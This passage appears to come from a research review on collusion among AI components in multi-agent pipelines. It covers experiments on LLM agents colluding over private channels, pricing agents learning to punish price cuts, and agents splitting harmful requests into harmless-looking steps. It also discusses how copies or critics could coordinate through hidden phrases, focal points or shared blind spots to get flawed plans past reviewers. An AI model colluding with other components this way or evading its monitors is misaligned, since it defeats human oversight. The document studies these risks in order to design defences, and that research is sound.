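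In the first game, Liar's Bar, players make claims about cards they have placed face down, and only the next player can challenge a claim. With the private channel, colluding players challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. They shared their hands in about 80% of their messages and promised not to challenge each other in about 74%. In the second game, Cleanup, players collect apples but must also clean a river so that more apples can grow.

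Zeng and Rudzicz measured how equally the players shared the rewards, with 1 meaning perfect equality:

| | No secret tool | Private channel | Shared hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

The hint reduced equality about a third as much as the private channel did in Liar's Bar, and a little over half as much in Cleanup. The Cleanup comparison favours the channel, because players received the channel after five of the 20 games but the hint only after ten. Blocking messages would therefore have left a substantial part of the effect.

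These figures come from small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only three random seeds. The hint given to the players also included ways to collude, such as not challenging each other, so it is a much stronger common source than an ordinary user request. It is closer to a harmful instruction that P1 gets both critics to read.

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether agents would accept secret tools if they were free to refuse them. Ten of 12 models accepted both at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the tools as unfair to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. These two models still refused the channel when the researchers removed only the statement that the advantage was unfair. When the researchers also removed the adversarial language, leaving a neutral description, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time.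 A designer therefore can't rely on agents to leave a private channel unused.

Refusals prevented some alliances because both partners had to agree. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel but often chose Claude as its partner, so only 30% of its offers led to a working alliance. This supports Drexler's case for diverse components, although an agent that learned which partners refuse could ask a different one.

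### Talk in games where cooperation is welcome

Other experiments compare agents with and without communication, but they measure benign cooperation rather than collusion. In a stag hunt, players do best if they all hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone does badly. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that one-word messages raised cooperation in this game from 0% to 96.7% among four different models. When the players were two pairs, each from a single model family, cooperation was 52.2% without messages and 100% with them. A very small channel can be enough for cooperation when all the players gain from the same outcome, and similar models need it less.

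*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects in two-player games. It compared free conversation, number-only messages and no communication, using GPT-4o with cooperative or selfish personalities. In single-round games of Snowdrift, where each player would prefer the other to do the work, communication had no discernible effect. In a stag hunt between a cooperative player and a selfish one, free conversation visibly reduced cooperation.

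Agents made to communicate through numbers repeated certain numbers much more often than agents that produced numbers for no purpose. This suggests some structure in their signals, but it does not show that the other player understood them. The results also depend on the personalities in the instructions, so neither experiment supports a general rule that more communication produces more coordination.

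### No separate test of backflow or broadcast

No published experiment appears to remove only backflow, or only broadcast, while keeping the total amount of communication the same. The existing comparisons change several features at once:

| Experiment | Channel that changes | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | A private two-way channel between two agents | Secrecy and total capacity |
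| Agrawal and colleagues, messages on or off | Messages from every seller to all other sellers | Broadcast, replies and total capacity |
| Agrawal and colleagues, oversight | Messages of at most five characters after a violation | Monitoring and threats of punishment |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | A private two-way channel between two players | Secrecy, total capacity and an offer framed as an unfair advantage |
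| Buscemi and colleagues | Words or numbers between two players | Capacity and replies |

*GroupGuard* (2026) compares attackers that coordinate with the same number of attackers acting alone, on four types of network. The comparison changes the attackers' strategy but not their links. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) specifies a test in which sellers make announcements before choosing how to behave, and measures whether pairs then act together more often than usual. This test would show whether announcements support collusion, but not whether public announcements do so better than the same messages sent privately.

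Turning off messages in the double auction removes all 20 one-way links among the five sellers. If the researchers instead put the sellers in a fixed order and let each one message only later sellers, ten links would remain and no seller could reply to a message. Doubling the permitted length of each message would keep the total capacity the same. The researchers would also need to hide each seller's prices from the other sellers, since an earlier seller could otherwise read a reply in a later seller's next ask.

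## Experiments that change the shape of the whole network

The experiments with private channels mostly changed a single link. Other experiments keep the same agents but change who can communicate with whom across the whole network. They measure how fast agents agree, where private information travels, how often the system completes harmful requests, or how well it does its work. None measures collusion directly, so each result is relevant to collusion only through an ability that colluders would also need.

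### Agreement on dense and sparse networks

Colluders need a shared convention, such as a phrase they both treat as a signal. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game to study how conventions form. In each interaction, two connected agents each choose one of two words, and both gain if the words match. An agent's choice depends on its last five interactions, and it gets no reward for agreement across the whole population.

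Querying a live model at every interaction would cost too much, so the researchers used policies that an earlier study had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy gives the probability that the model will produce each word for every possible memory. Each simulation had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, all with the same policy, on one of four networks:

| Network | Average neighbours per agent, with 10,000 agents |
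|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 |
| Uneven, with a few highly connected hubs | 8.64 |
| Nearly even | 4.76 |
| Regular | Exactly 4 |

For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest on the fully connected network and slowest on the regular one. QwQ-32B had the largest delay, taking between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the regular network as on the fully connected one, depending on the word pair. When each agent had 16 neighbours instead of four, it never took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama did not follow this order on eight of the 11 word pairs, and on three of those eight the order was reversed.

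Sparseness mostly delays agreement rather than preventing it, because these networks are connected and their links run both ways. When two groups of agents use different words, at least one link joins them. The agents at its ends keep failing to match, and either may change its word, so disagreement can last a long time but is rarely stable. Distances are also short. An agent with four neighbours can have 12 agents two links away and 36 three links away, so a typical pair among 10,000 agents is only about eight links apart.

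This process can't run between the proposers in the seven-component pipeline. P1 receives nothing from P2, so a mismatch between them never changes what either does next. But Passaro and colleagues did not test any one-way network, so their results can't show how much protection such a network gives.

Removing links sometimes helped agents agree. With Llama's policy and the words "young" and "old", fully connected populations never reached consensus, while those on the two sparsest networks always did. When the researchers reshuffled all the links before every interaction, the sparse populations failed too. The agreement therefore depended on agents meeting the same few neighbours repeatedly, as components with fixed links do. This result covers one word pair and one model. A second pair that failed on the full network reached consensus only on the smallest regular network, in 10% of runs.

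The shape of the network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word usually won in every condition. The agents shared a bias from the start, and cutting links does not remove it.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

The researchers also tested how easily a minority could change an established convention. They started with 10,000 agents that all used one word, then replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. The critical minority is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median critical minority over all models and word pairs.

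| Network | Committed agents at the hubs | At random | At the least connected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly even | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the uneven network, this means 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 chosen at random or 3,490 at the edges. The results vary a lot around the medians, as the hub mean of 9.0% shows.

Committed agents resemble a coalition that agreed on its aim beforehand and never compromises. They don't need to communicate with each other, so the experiment measures how much a coalition can influence other agents, not whether it could form. By this measure, sparse networks were often less safe. On the full network, a randomly placed minority needed to be a median of 28.8% of the population to overturn the word that Phi-4 agents preferred, but on the regular network it needed to be only 12.8%. With Llama agents, the change again went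 the other way, and the share needed rose from 23.7% to 30.7%.

The result for hubs supports monitoring central components more closely, but counting links would pick out the wrong components in the pipeline. Each critic has four links and J has only three, but J has more control over what E does. A hub in the naming game gets its influence from taking part in more interactions, whereas J gets it from its position.

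### A harmful request on a star, a chain and a mesh

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* tests systems that receive a harmful request from a malicious user. The researchers connected four specialist agents as a star, a chain or a mesh. Only the star had a fifth agent, an orchestrator. They recorded whether each system refused the request, carried out part of it or completed it. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks completed.

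| Model and setting | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, writing code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o, desktop computer | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, web browser | 9.0 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 70B, web browser | 27.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4, web browser | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4, writing code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
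| GPT-5.4, desktop computer | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

No shape was safest in every case. For GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest of the three shapes for browser tasks and the least risky for code and desktop tasks. With Llama, the star and the mesh differed by one task out of 100. Models with stronger safety training hardly varied across shapes on browser tasks. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of them on any shape, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 5%. The desktop results are less clear because there were only 44 harmful tasks, so the gap between 6.8% and 11.4% is two tasks.

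According to the researchers, the shape determines how much of the request each agent sees. A specialist in the star receives a small step, such as clicking a button, which looks harmless by itself. In the mesh, every agent sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the chain for writing code, the design agent's output makes the request look like an ordinary specification to later agents. Systems with this chain refused 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 84.4% for a single agent.

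This chain may not be strictly one-way. An appendix describes its control as "round-robin", which often means that agents take repeated turns. If they did, the last agent's output could reach the first, and the chain would be a ring.

The study also tested a form of broadcast in which every agent could see the complete history of actions and reasoning. With GPT-4o writing code, this raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% on the star but lowered them from 20.6% to 15.0% on the mesh. On the desktop mesh, they rose from 13.6% to 18.2%. Shared history can help agents recognise a harmful plan or carry it out, so these results support neither a general ban on broadcast nor a general preference for it.

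The user supplied the harmful goal, so the agents had no aim of their own and did not need to collude. But the experiment shows a drawback of telling each component only what its task needs. E receives J's instructions without the plans or critiques behind them, much like a specialist in the star. If J colluded with P1 and divided a harmful plan into small steps, E would have little basis for refusing.

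### Where secrets travel

An agreed phrase hidden in a plan is useful only if it reaches the right component. Experiments on leaks give some idea of how far ordinary content spreads when no one is trying to spread it. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, in which one agent is allowed to know a secret that others are not. They began with two agents, then added more in different arrangements. They mainly measured the share of scenarios in which the secret reached one of the added agents.

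With seven agents, the model Qwen3-32B and no attacker, the results were:

| Arrangement of seven agents | Secret reached an added agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Star with one coordinator | 35.3% | 31.1% to 39.6% |
| Fully connected | 44.1% | 39.8% to 48.6% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 49.9% | 45.5% to 54.3% |

Ogundoyin and Ikram emphasise that the rate at which the secret leaked to added agents rose from 0% with two agents to 52.2% in the hierarchy under their strongest attack. The 0% is true by definition, because a two-agent system has no added agents. The differences among the seven-agent groups are more informative, and they don't follow the number of links. The fully connected group has the most links but leaked to added agents less often than the hierarchy. Group size made little difference in fully connected groups, with rates of 45.6%, 44.1% and 44.7% for four, seven and ten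 agents.

Two other measures in the paper are hard to reconcile. At least one unauthorised disclosure occurred in 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios, whatever the arrangement, but the secret reached an unauthorised recipient in 84.3% to 86.0%. By the definitions given, every scenario in the second group should also be in the first, so the two measures must count something differently. The comparison in the table uses neither.

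How the arrangements ranked also depended on the model and the software. Only Qwen3-32B clearly leaked most in the hierarchy. In groups larger than two, GPT-5-mini passed the secret to added agents in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9.3% to 11.5%, with little difference between arrangements. These experiments used the LangGraph toolkit. When the researchers repeated them with Qwen3-32B in AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate fell from 49.9% to 24.7%, and the fully connected groups leaked the most.

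Differences between runs of the hierarchy may explain why. In some runs, at least one added agent was in direct contact with the agent that disclosed the secret, while in others the secret had to pass through an intermediary to reach any added agent.

| | Direct contact | Intermediary needed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| LangGraph | 55.9% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, each intermediary had to repeat the secret in a new message, so the secret could drop out at any step. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can use, so extra steps made no clear difference. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation consistent with their traces but not proven. If it is right, two systems with the same declared graph can have very different effective graphs. A designer then can't assume that a path through honest components will filter information.

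Leaks of this kind don't require a shared goal, and the agents weren't trying to hide anything, so the leak rates don't estimate how often colluders would succeed. In a test closer to collusion, the researchers combined what two agents had seen, in cases where neither had the secret, and checked whether the combination revealed it. They confirmed no such case among 172,949 pairs, but these agents had not tried to split the secret into pieces, as a coalition might.

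### Coordination through neighbours only

Restricting links also affects the system's intended work. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups in which each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours. The agents had to solve five problems, including electing one leader, agreeing on 0 or 1, and choosing coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end and no coordinator was unnecessary. A group succeeded only if its agents' answers together formed a valid solution.

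On networks of four to 16 agents, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems, while Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 26%. Agreeing on 0 or 1 was easy for most models, and two of the ten always succeeded. Choosing coordinators was much harder, with success rates from 7% to 73%. By analogy, a coalition would likely find it harder to divide up roles than to settle on one of two signals. These models are from early 2025, so newer ones may do better at both tasks.

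In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell to nearly zero on networks of 100 agents. Part of this drop may come from the strict scoring. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of giving a suitable answer, a group of 16 would succeed 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶) and a group of 100 would succeed 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The benchmark has no comparison in which the same agents can all message each other, so it can't isolate how much performance drops when agents can message only their neighbours.

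Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including mistaken claims about the network. Nakamura and colleagues found that false claims often spread less where honest agents could compare reports. Both findings suggest that agents need to cross-check what they are told.

### Teams with and without contact between members

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares team structures more directly. It tests nine models on six kinds of task, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget for every structure. In an independent team, members send their results to an aggregator and receive nothing from each other. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the members and checks their work. In a decentralised team, all members debate each other. The table shows the change in success rate relative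 to a single agent.

| Task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The independent team is the closest to a one-way graph, and it did worst of the teams on all four tasks. In planning, its success rate was 17.0%, compared with 33.2% for the decentralised team and 56.8% for a single agent. The planning tasks need a few steps in the right order, so dividing them among agents hurt performance however the agents were linked. In financial analysis, where members can research different questions in parallel, even the independent team did much better than a single agent.

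These figures probably overstate the drawbacks of one-way links. The aggregator only joined the members' results, without comparing them or taking a vote. The seven-component pipeline has two critics and a judge for that, and none of them needs a link back to the proposers. A fairer test would give both teams the same checking stages and change only whether the members could reply. The independent team also had the advantage of lower coordination overhead, at 58% of the single agent's work, compared with 263% for the decentralised team and 285% for the centralised one.

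Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors are estimates, based on the text that agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, errors grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Failed planning tasks could not have grown 17-fold, because a single agent failed 43.2% of them, and a team that failed every one would have only 2.3 times as many failures.

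The best structure depended on the task in other work too. On command-line tasks, Kim and colleagues' independent teams did 2% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did 19% worse. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varies how work is split between a central planner and agents acting for themselves, and finds no split that is best for all kinds of task. Designers therefore can't assume that restricting links reduces performance by the same amount on every task.

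### What a later stage cannot ask

Recorded failures suggest where problems arise in a pipeline. In the 851 runs that Liu and colleagues sorted by structure, agents in layered pipelines withheld information or ignored their input more often than chance would predict. Systems with a shared message pool had more trouble with inconsistency and departures from the specification. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰), but the structures also differed in their frameworks and tasks. The researchers report a similar pattern in 408 further runs that all used the same code base.

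*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each know the connector type of one part and must together judge whether the parts fit. Neither knows the other part's type, so each gives a probability of 50%. If both pass only that number to a third agent, it can do no better than chance, although the two connector types together would settle the question. If the third agent could ask each of them for its connector type, it would be right every time. On a one-way link, the third agent can't ask, so someone must foresee the question and include the answer in the message.

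A message can contain the right facts and still make a requirement sound optional. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied workflows in which an early agent correctly finds that a condition must be met before anyone acts. After a handoff, the next agent may treat that requirement as a caveat, mention it and go ahead anyway. In the pipeline, C1 might write that a plan must not run until someone has backed up the data. If J's instructions say only that a backup is advisable, E can't check what C1 meant. This can happen without collusion, but from the outside it could look much the same as J weakening the objection on purpose.

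These losses compound across handoffs. Suppose each of the three handoffs from P1 to E drops a given requirement 10% of the time. The requirement then reaches E 73% of the time (0.9³). If each receiver could question its predecessor and recover four out of five dropped requirements, the figure would be 94% (0.98³). If a plan has five requirements, all five would reach E 21% of the time without questions and 74% of the time with them. These figures assume that the losses are independent and that the receiver knows when to ask, which is often the harder part.

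In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured a loss of this kind in 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played each world eight times and kept its whole history, while a chain of eight agents played once each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. An agent without a note almost always failed, but a 300-character statement of the rules was enough for it to succeed.

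All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history did not pass through the notes, and after eight agents the chain had got about as far as the single agent did in four games. Telling the agents to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. Stronger models lost less in easy worlds but had the same problem in harder ones.

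The loss disappeared when each agent received the complete record of all earlier games. When agents still played from a short note but the writer of each note could consult the full record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss had been largest. Most of the damage therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. In Liu's games, nobody had to question an earlier agent because its full record was enough.

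This remedy allows no backflow, since the record travels only forward. But it gives each agent the full history before it, which takes 28 links instead of seven for eight agents and amounts to broadcast.

In the seven-component pipeline, giving E the original plans and critiques would let it notice if J weakened an objection. It would also let P1 send E a hidden phrase directly. A designer could limit such hidden messages by sending E only the critics' binding requirements, in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. That would preserve the requirements the designer had anticipated, but E still couldn't ask about anything else.

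## Coordination among components that exchange no messages

Components can act alike for reasons unrelated to the links between them. Two critics trained on the same text may overlook the same flaw, and two sellers who never speak can still watch each other's prices and keep them high. The most detailed evidence comes from pricing software, although it involves a channel that is easy to miss.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts

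In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The products were similar but not identical, so a firm that cut its price won only some of the other's customers. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit.

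The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, a program updated one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation),

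where α is the learning rate and δ, the discount factor, was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and came to choose the price with the highest entry more and more often. Nobody gave them any information about demand or told them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

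A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Once the programs' behaviour settled, the gain was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut would pay. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period (in one example by 13%, from 1.78 to about 1.54), and both then gradually returned to their old prices, mostly within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. The pattern resembles Christiano's cookie truce, except that the punishment is temporary and the programs learned the pattern by trial and error.

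Learning was very slow, taking an average of 850,000 periods in a typical setting. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Many other learning algorithms don't reach collusive outcomes. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard algorithms, not including Q-learning, with each other and with themselves in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices.

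### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was a program.

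The agents' profits came close to the monopoly level under one wording of the instructions. When the instructions instead included a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents also tended to follow each other's price increases and cuts, which is consistent with rewards and punishments.

Later models show the same tendency, but less strongly. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first wording, the average profit per firm was 27.19, about 43% of the way from the competitive level (22.29) to the monopoly level (33.75). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and 29% with the second. The tendency also appears when agents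 choose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them.

Collusion is usually harder with more sellers. The profit gain of the Q-learning programs fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which used agents running on a small DeepSeek model, two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion, three took 208 and four took 542, while five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. These results support Drexler's condition on numbers, but the pattern isn't reliable. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents held the highest permitted price from period 74 to the end.

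### A public price is a broadcast

None of these sellers sent a message, but, as in the double auction, each could see what the others had charged. The visible prices acted as a broadcast, and information could flow back to a seller because a rival's next price could serve as a reply. The experiments show that banning messages does little to prevent collusion while actions remain visible, but they don't show that components can collude without any channel.

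Hiding the components' actions does reduce collusion. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, the profit gain fell to little more than the coarse set of available prices would produce by itself. Bichler and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the joint-profit price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did replacing the detailed price history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

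The agents' written notes also changed, with 96% to 99% discussing the rival when histories were detailed and prices visible, but only 3% to 6% when histories were summarized and prices hidden. Such notes are not a reliable record of how a model makes decisions, but here they were consistent with the change in prices.

Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In another run, one agent could see both prices while the other saw only its own sales and profits. The second agent still learned that high prices sold, because its rival kept returning to them. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with 0.36 in a run where both agents could see the prices. Both averages were above the competitive range, which ended at about 0.13. Each came from a single run, so the exact gap between them means little, but the second agent had clearly learned something about its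 rival from its own profit.

In the seven-component pipeline, no proposer sees another's plan or learns whether J accepted it, so the proposers can't punish each other during a task. Training could change this if developers reward P1 whenever J prefers its plan to those of P2 and P3. P1's reward then depends on what the other two wrote, so its private score can carry information about them, as with the hidden prices.

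### Matching on the obvious choice

Two components that never observe each other may still match if one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Suppose that two components must each pick the same plan from a list of 1,024. If both pick at random, they match once in 1,024 tries, or about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that each picks one conspicuous plan with probability s and otherwise picks at random from the rest. They match with probability

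s² + (1 − s)²/1,023.

If two components each pick the conspicuous plan 50% of the time, they match 25% of the time, and if each picks it 90% of the time, they match 81% of the time. Even if each picks it only 10% of the time, they match about 11 times as often as they would by chance. To guarantee a match by message, one component would have to send the other 10 bits.

A focal point is much less flexible than a 10-bit message, which can name any plan on the list. The plan that stands out may be harmless or useless to a coalition. If only P1 knows that plan 700 contains a useful flaw, nothing about the list will lead C1 to it. The designer can also look for focal points by giving the same model the same list many times and recording which plans it chooses.

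*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this question in language models, using two coordination games from a 2010 study by Bardsley and colleagues. It also reviews competing explanations of how people find focal points. In one, each player predicts what a less sophisticated player would choose. In another, called team reasoning, each player asks which choice would be best for the pair.

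In the stag hunt described earlier, pairs from the same model family cooperated more often without messages than pairs of different models did, and in the naming game a shared bias usually decided which word won. Both experiments offered only two options, so they don't show how often two models would agree on one plan out of 1,024.

### Shared training and copies

Components built on the same model share its training, so they all bring the same habits to their first task, although a diagram of the running system doesn't show this connection. Training also becomes a channel, like the loops across tasks, if developers later train the model on the system's own outputs. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by keeping the agents' queries out of the models' training data, but they left open how serious a concern it would be elsewhere.

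According to one argument, sufficiently capable systems could conspire without ever discussing it, even if they weren't copies of each other. Better reasoners make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes, so their reasoning becomes more alike as they improve. Each can then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and concludes that they will make the same choice it does, whether to conspire or to betray the rest. If they would all do better by conspiring than by betraying each other, they conspire. People can't join the arrangement because they can't predict the systems in this way.

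The payoffs below show the conditions this argument requires. Two critics, C1 and C2, review a flawed plan. If only one critic flags the plan, the designer pays that critic a bonus. Each cell lists C1's payoff first.

| | C2 passes the plan | C2 flags it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 passes the plan | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| C1 flags it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If C1 treats C2's choice as fixed, flagging the plan is always better, because it yields 3 instead of 2 if C2 passes the plan and 1 instead of 0 if C2 flags it. But suppose C1 believes that C2 will make the same choice as C1 with probability m, whichever choice that is. Passing the plan then has an expected value of 2m, and flagging it has an expected value of m + 3(1 − m), so passing is better when m is above 3/4.

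The designer can raise this threshold by increasing the reward for flagging alone. With a reward of r, the threshold is r/(1 + r), so a reward of 9 raises it to 90% and one of 99 to 99%. If the critics are exact copies with identical inputs and no randomness, m is 1, and no reward is large enough to give copies that reason in this way an incentive to defect.

Adam Jermyn objected to Drexler's proposal because copies of a model could coordinate without exchanging messages. Such coordination depends on a component treating its own choice as a guide to its copy's choice. Jermyn said he would be much less worried if engineers could build a model that treated its copy as a separate agent, but he knew of no way to do so.

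The argument about convergence is weaker for components that aren't copies. Even if there is one best action for a given goal and situation, C1 and J have different tasks and information, so good reasoning could lead them to different actions. To coordinate, each would have to work out what the other knows. Copies of current models can match without such reasoning because the same weights and input tend to produce similar outputs.

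### Drexler's replies

Drexler accepted that copies may give identical deceptive answers to the same question, and that they might support each other's deceptions even when their questions differ. He wrote that a designer must therefore treat several copies as one source of information for some purposes. He also pointed out that many people take solving alignment to mean being able to trust a single copy, and he considered trusting one riskier than anything he proposed.

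Restricting communication can prevent coordination that requires new shared knowledge, even among copies. If critic C1 discovers during a task that J never reads the last page of a critique, it can't tell critic C2. But if both critics can discover a fact from the plan itself, they don't need a message to share it. The restriction therefore protects against coordination that depends on what one component learns alone, and a designer can extend that protection by giving the components different inputs.

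Drexler also suggested denying the components a shared clock, so that they can't act simultaneously or in a planned sequence. Otherwise, two copies might both start approving bad plans on a certain date. For this to work, the designer must also remove dates from prompts, documents and file records. Even then, the copies could wait for an event that both can see, such as the appearance of a particular product name in the user's request.

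His remaining suggestion was to save a system's state, rerun it under altered conditions and compare its behaviour. The pricing experiments show that researchers can do this on a large scale. Fish and colleagues rewound their 42 main runs to early periods and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Their design called for 3,024 such reruns, and the agents set substantially higher prices. A designer could similarly remove a suspicious phrase from P1's plan and rerun C1 to see whether its objections return, although this method works only for conditions that somebody thinks to test.

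### When two critics miss the same flaws

Shared training can cause harm even if no component has any reason to collude. Suppose that C1 and C2 each miss 10% of flaws. If p is each critic's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same flaw is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Both critics miss the flaw | C2 misses a flaw that C1 missed |
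|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

If the correlation between the two critics' misses is 0.5, more than half of the flaws that get past C1 also get past C2, although C2 catches 90% of flaws overall. Testing each critic separately would not reveal this. If the designer plants 1,000 known flaws and gives them all to both critics, both should miss about 10 of the same flaws at a correlation of 0, 55 at 0.5, and 100 at 1.

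Adding similar critics may not help much either. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because all the critics respond identically to half of the flaws and independently to the other half. The probability that k critics all miss a flaw is then

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ.

By this calculation, two critics would both miss 5.5% of flaws and three would all miss 5.05%. Adding more critics never brings the figure below 5%. Three fully independent critics would all miss only 0.1%.

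Shared blind spots aren't collusion as defined here, because the critics aren't coordinating towards any goal. But if P1 knows what both critics will miss, it can get a flawed plan past them without their help. If P1 is another copy of the same model, it may also introduce such flaws by accident, because it can't see them either.

### Changing the components, inputs and incentives

Using different models for different roles is the obvious way to reduce shared habits, and the stag-hunt result offers some support for it. Giving the same model different instructions is a weaker form of diversity. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with the two wordings, both still set prices above the competitive level, but the agent with the first wording charged less than it did against an opponent with the same wording. Bichler and colleagues mixed agents that received information and chose prices in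 different ways, and found no consistent result. Two sellers often kept prices high, but three-seller markets that mixed two kinds of agent ended at or near competitive prices.

Different models may also be more alike than they appear, because they learn from much of the same text. Before relying on a second model as an independent critic, the designer can plant flaws and check whether both models miss the same ones.

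Giving critics different inputs can remove a shared cue. The designer could reword a plan separately for each critic, or have each critic review a different part. Rewording might remove a phrase the critics had agreed to use as a cue, but it would leave a flaw that neither critic can recognise. Dividing the plan leaves the critics with less shared input, but then only one critic checks each part. The pricing evidence supports this approach only indirectly, because replacing detailed histories with summaries lowered prices without giving the sellers different kinds of input.

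Changing what the components gain can also reduce collusion without changing any link between them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compared three such remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level under the first wording. Adding a seller that set random prices had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller.

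The pipeline's designer could plant flaws in some plans and penalise critics that pass them, as long as the critics can't tell planted flaws from real ones. The designer could also have a critic from another developer review some of the plans, without telling C1 and C2 which ones. Each would then have to allow for a reviewer whose habits it doesn't share.

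## Evidence from people: laboratory networks and price-fixing cartels

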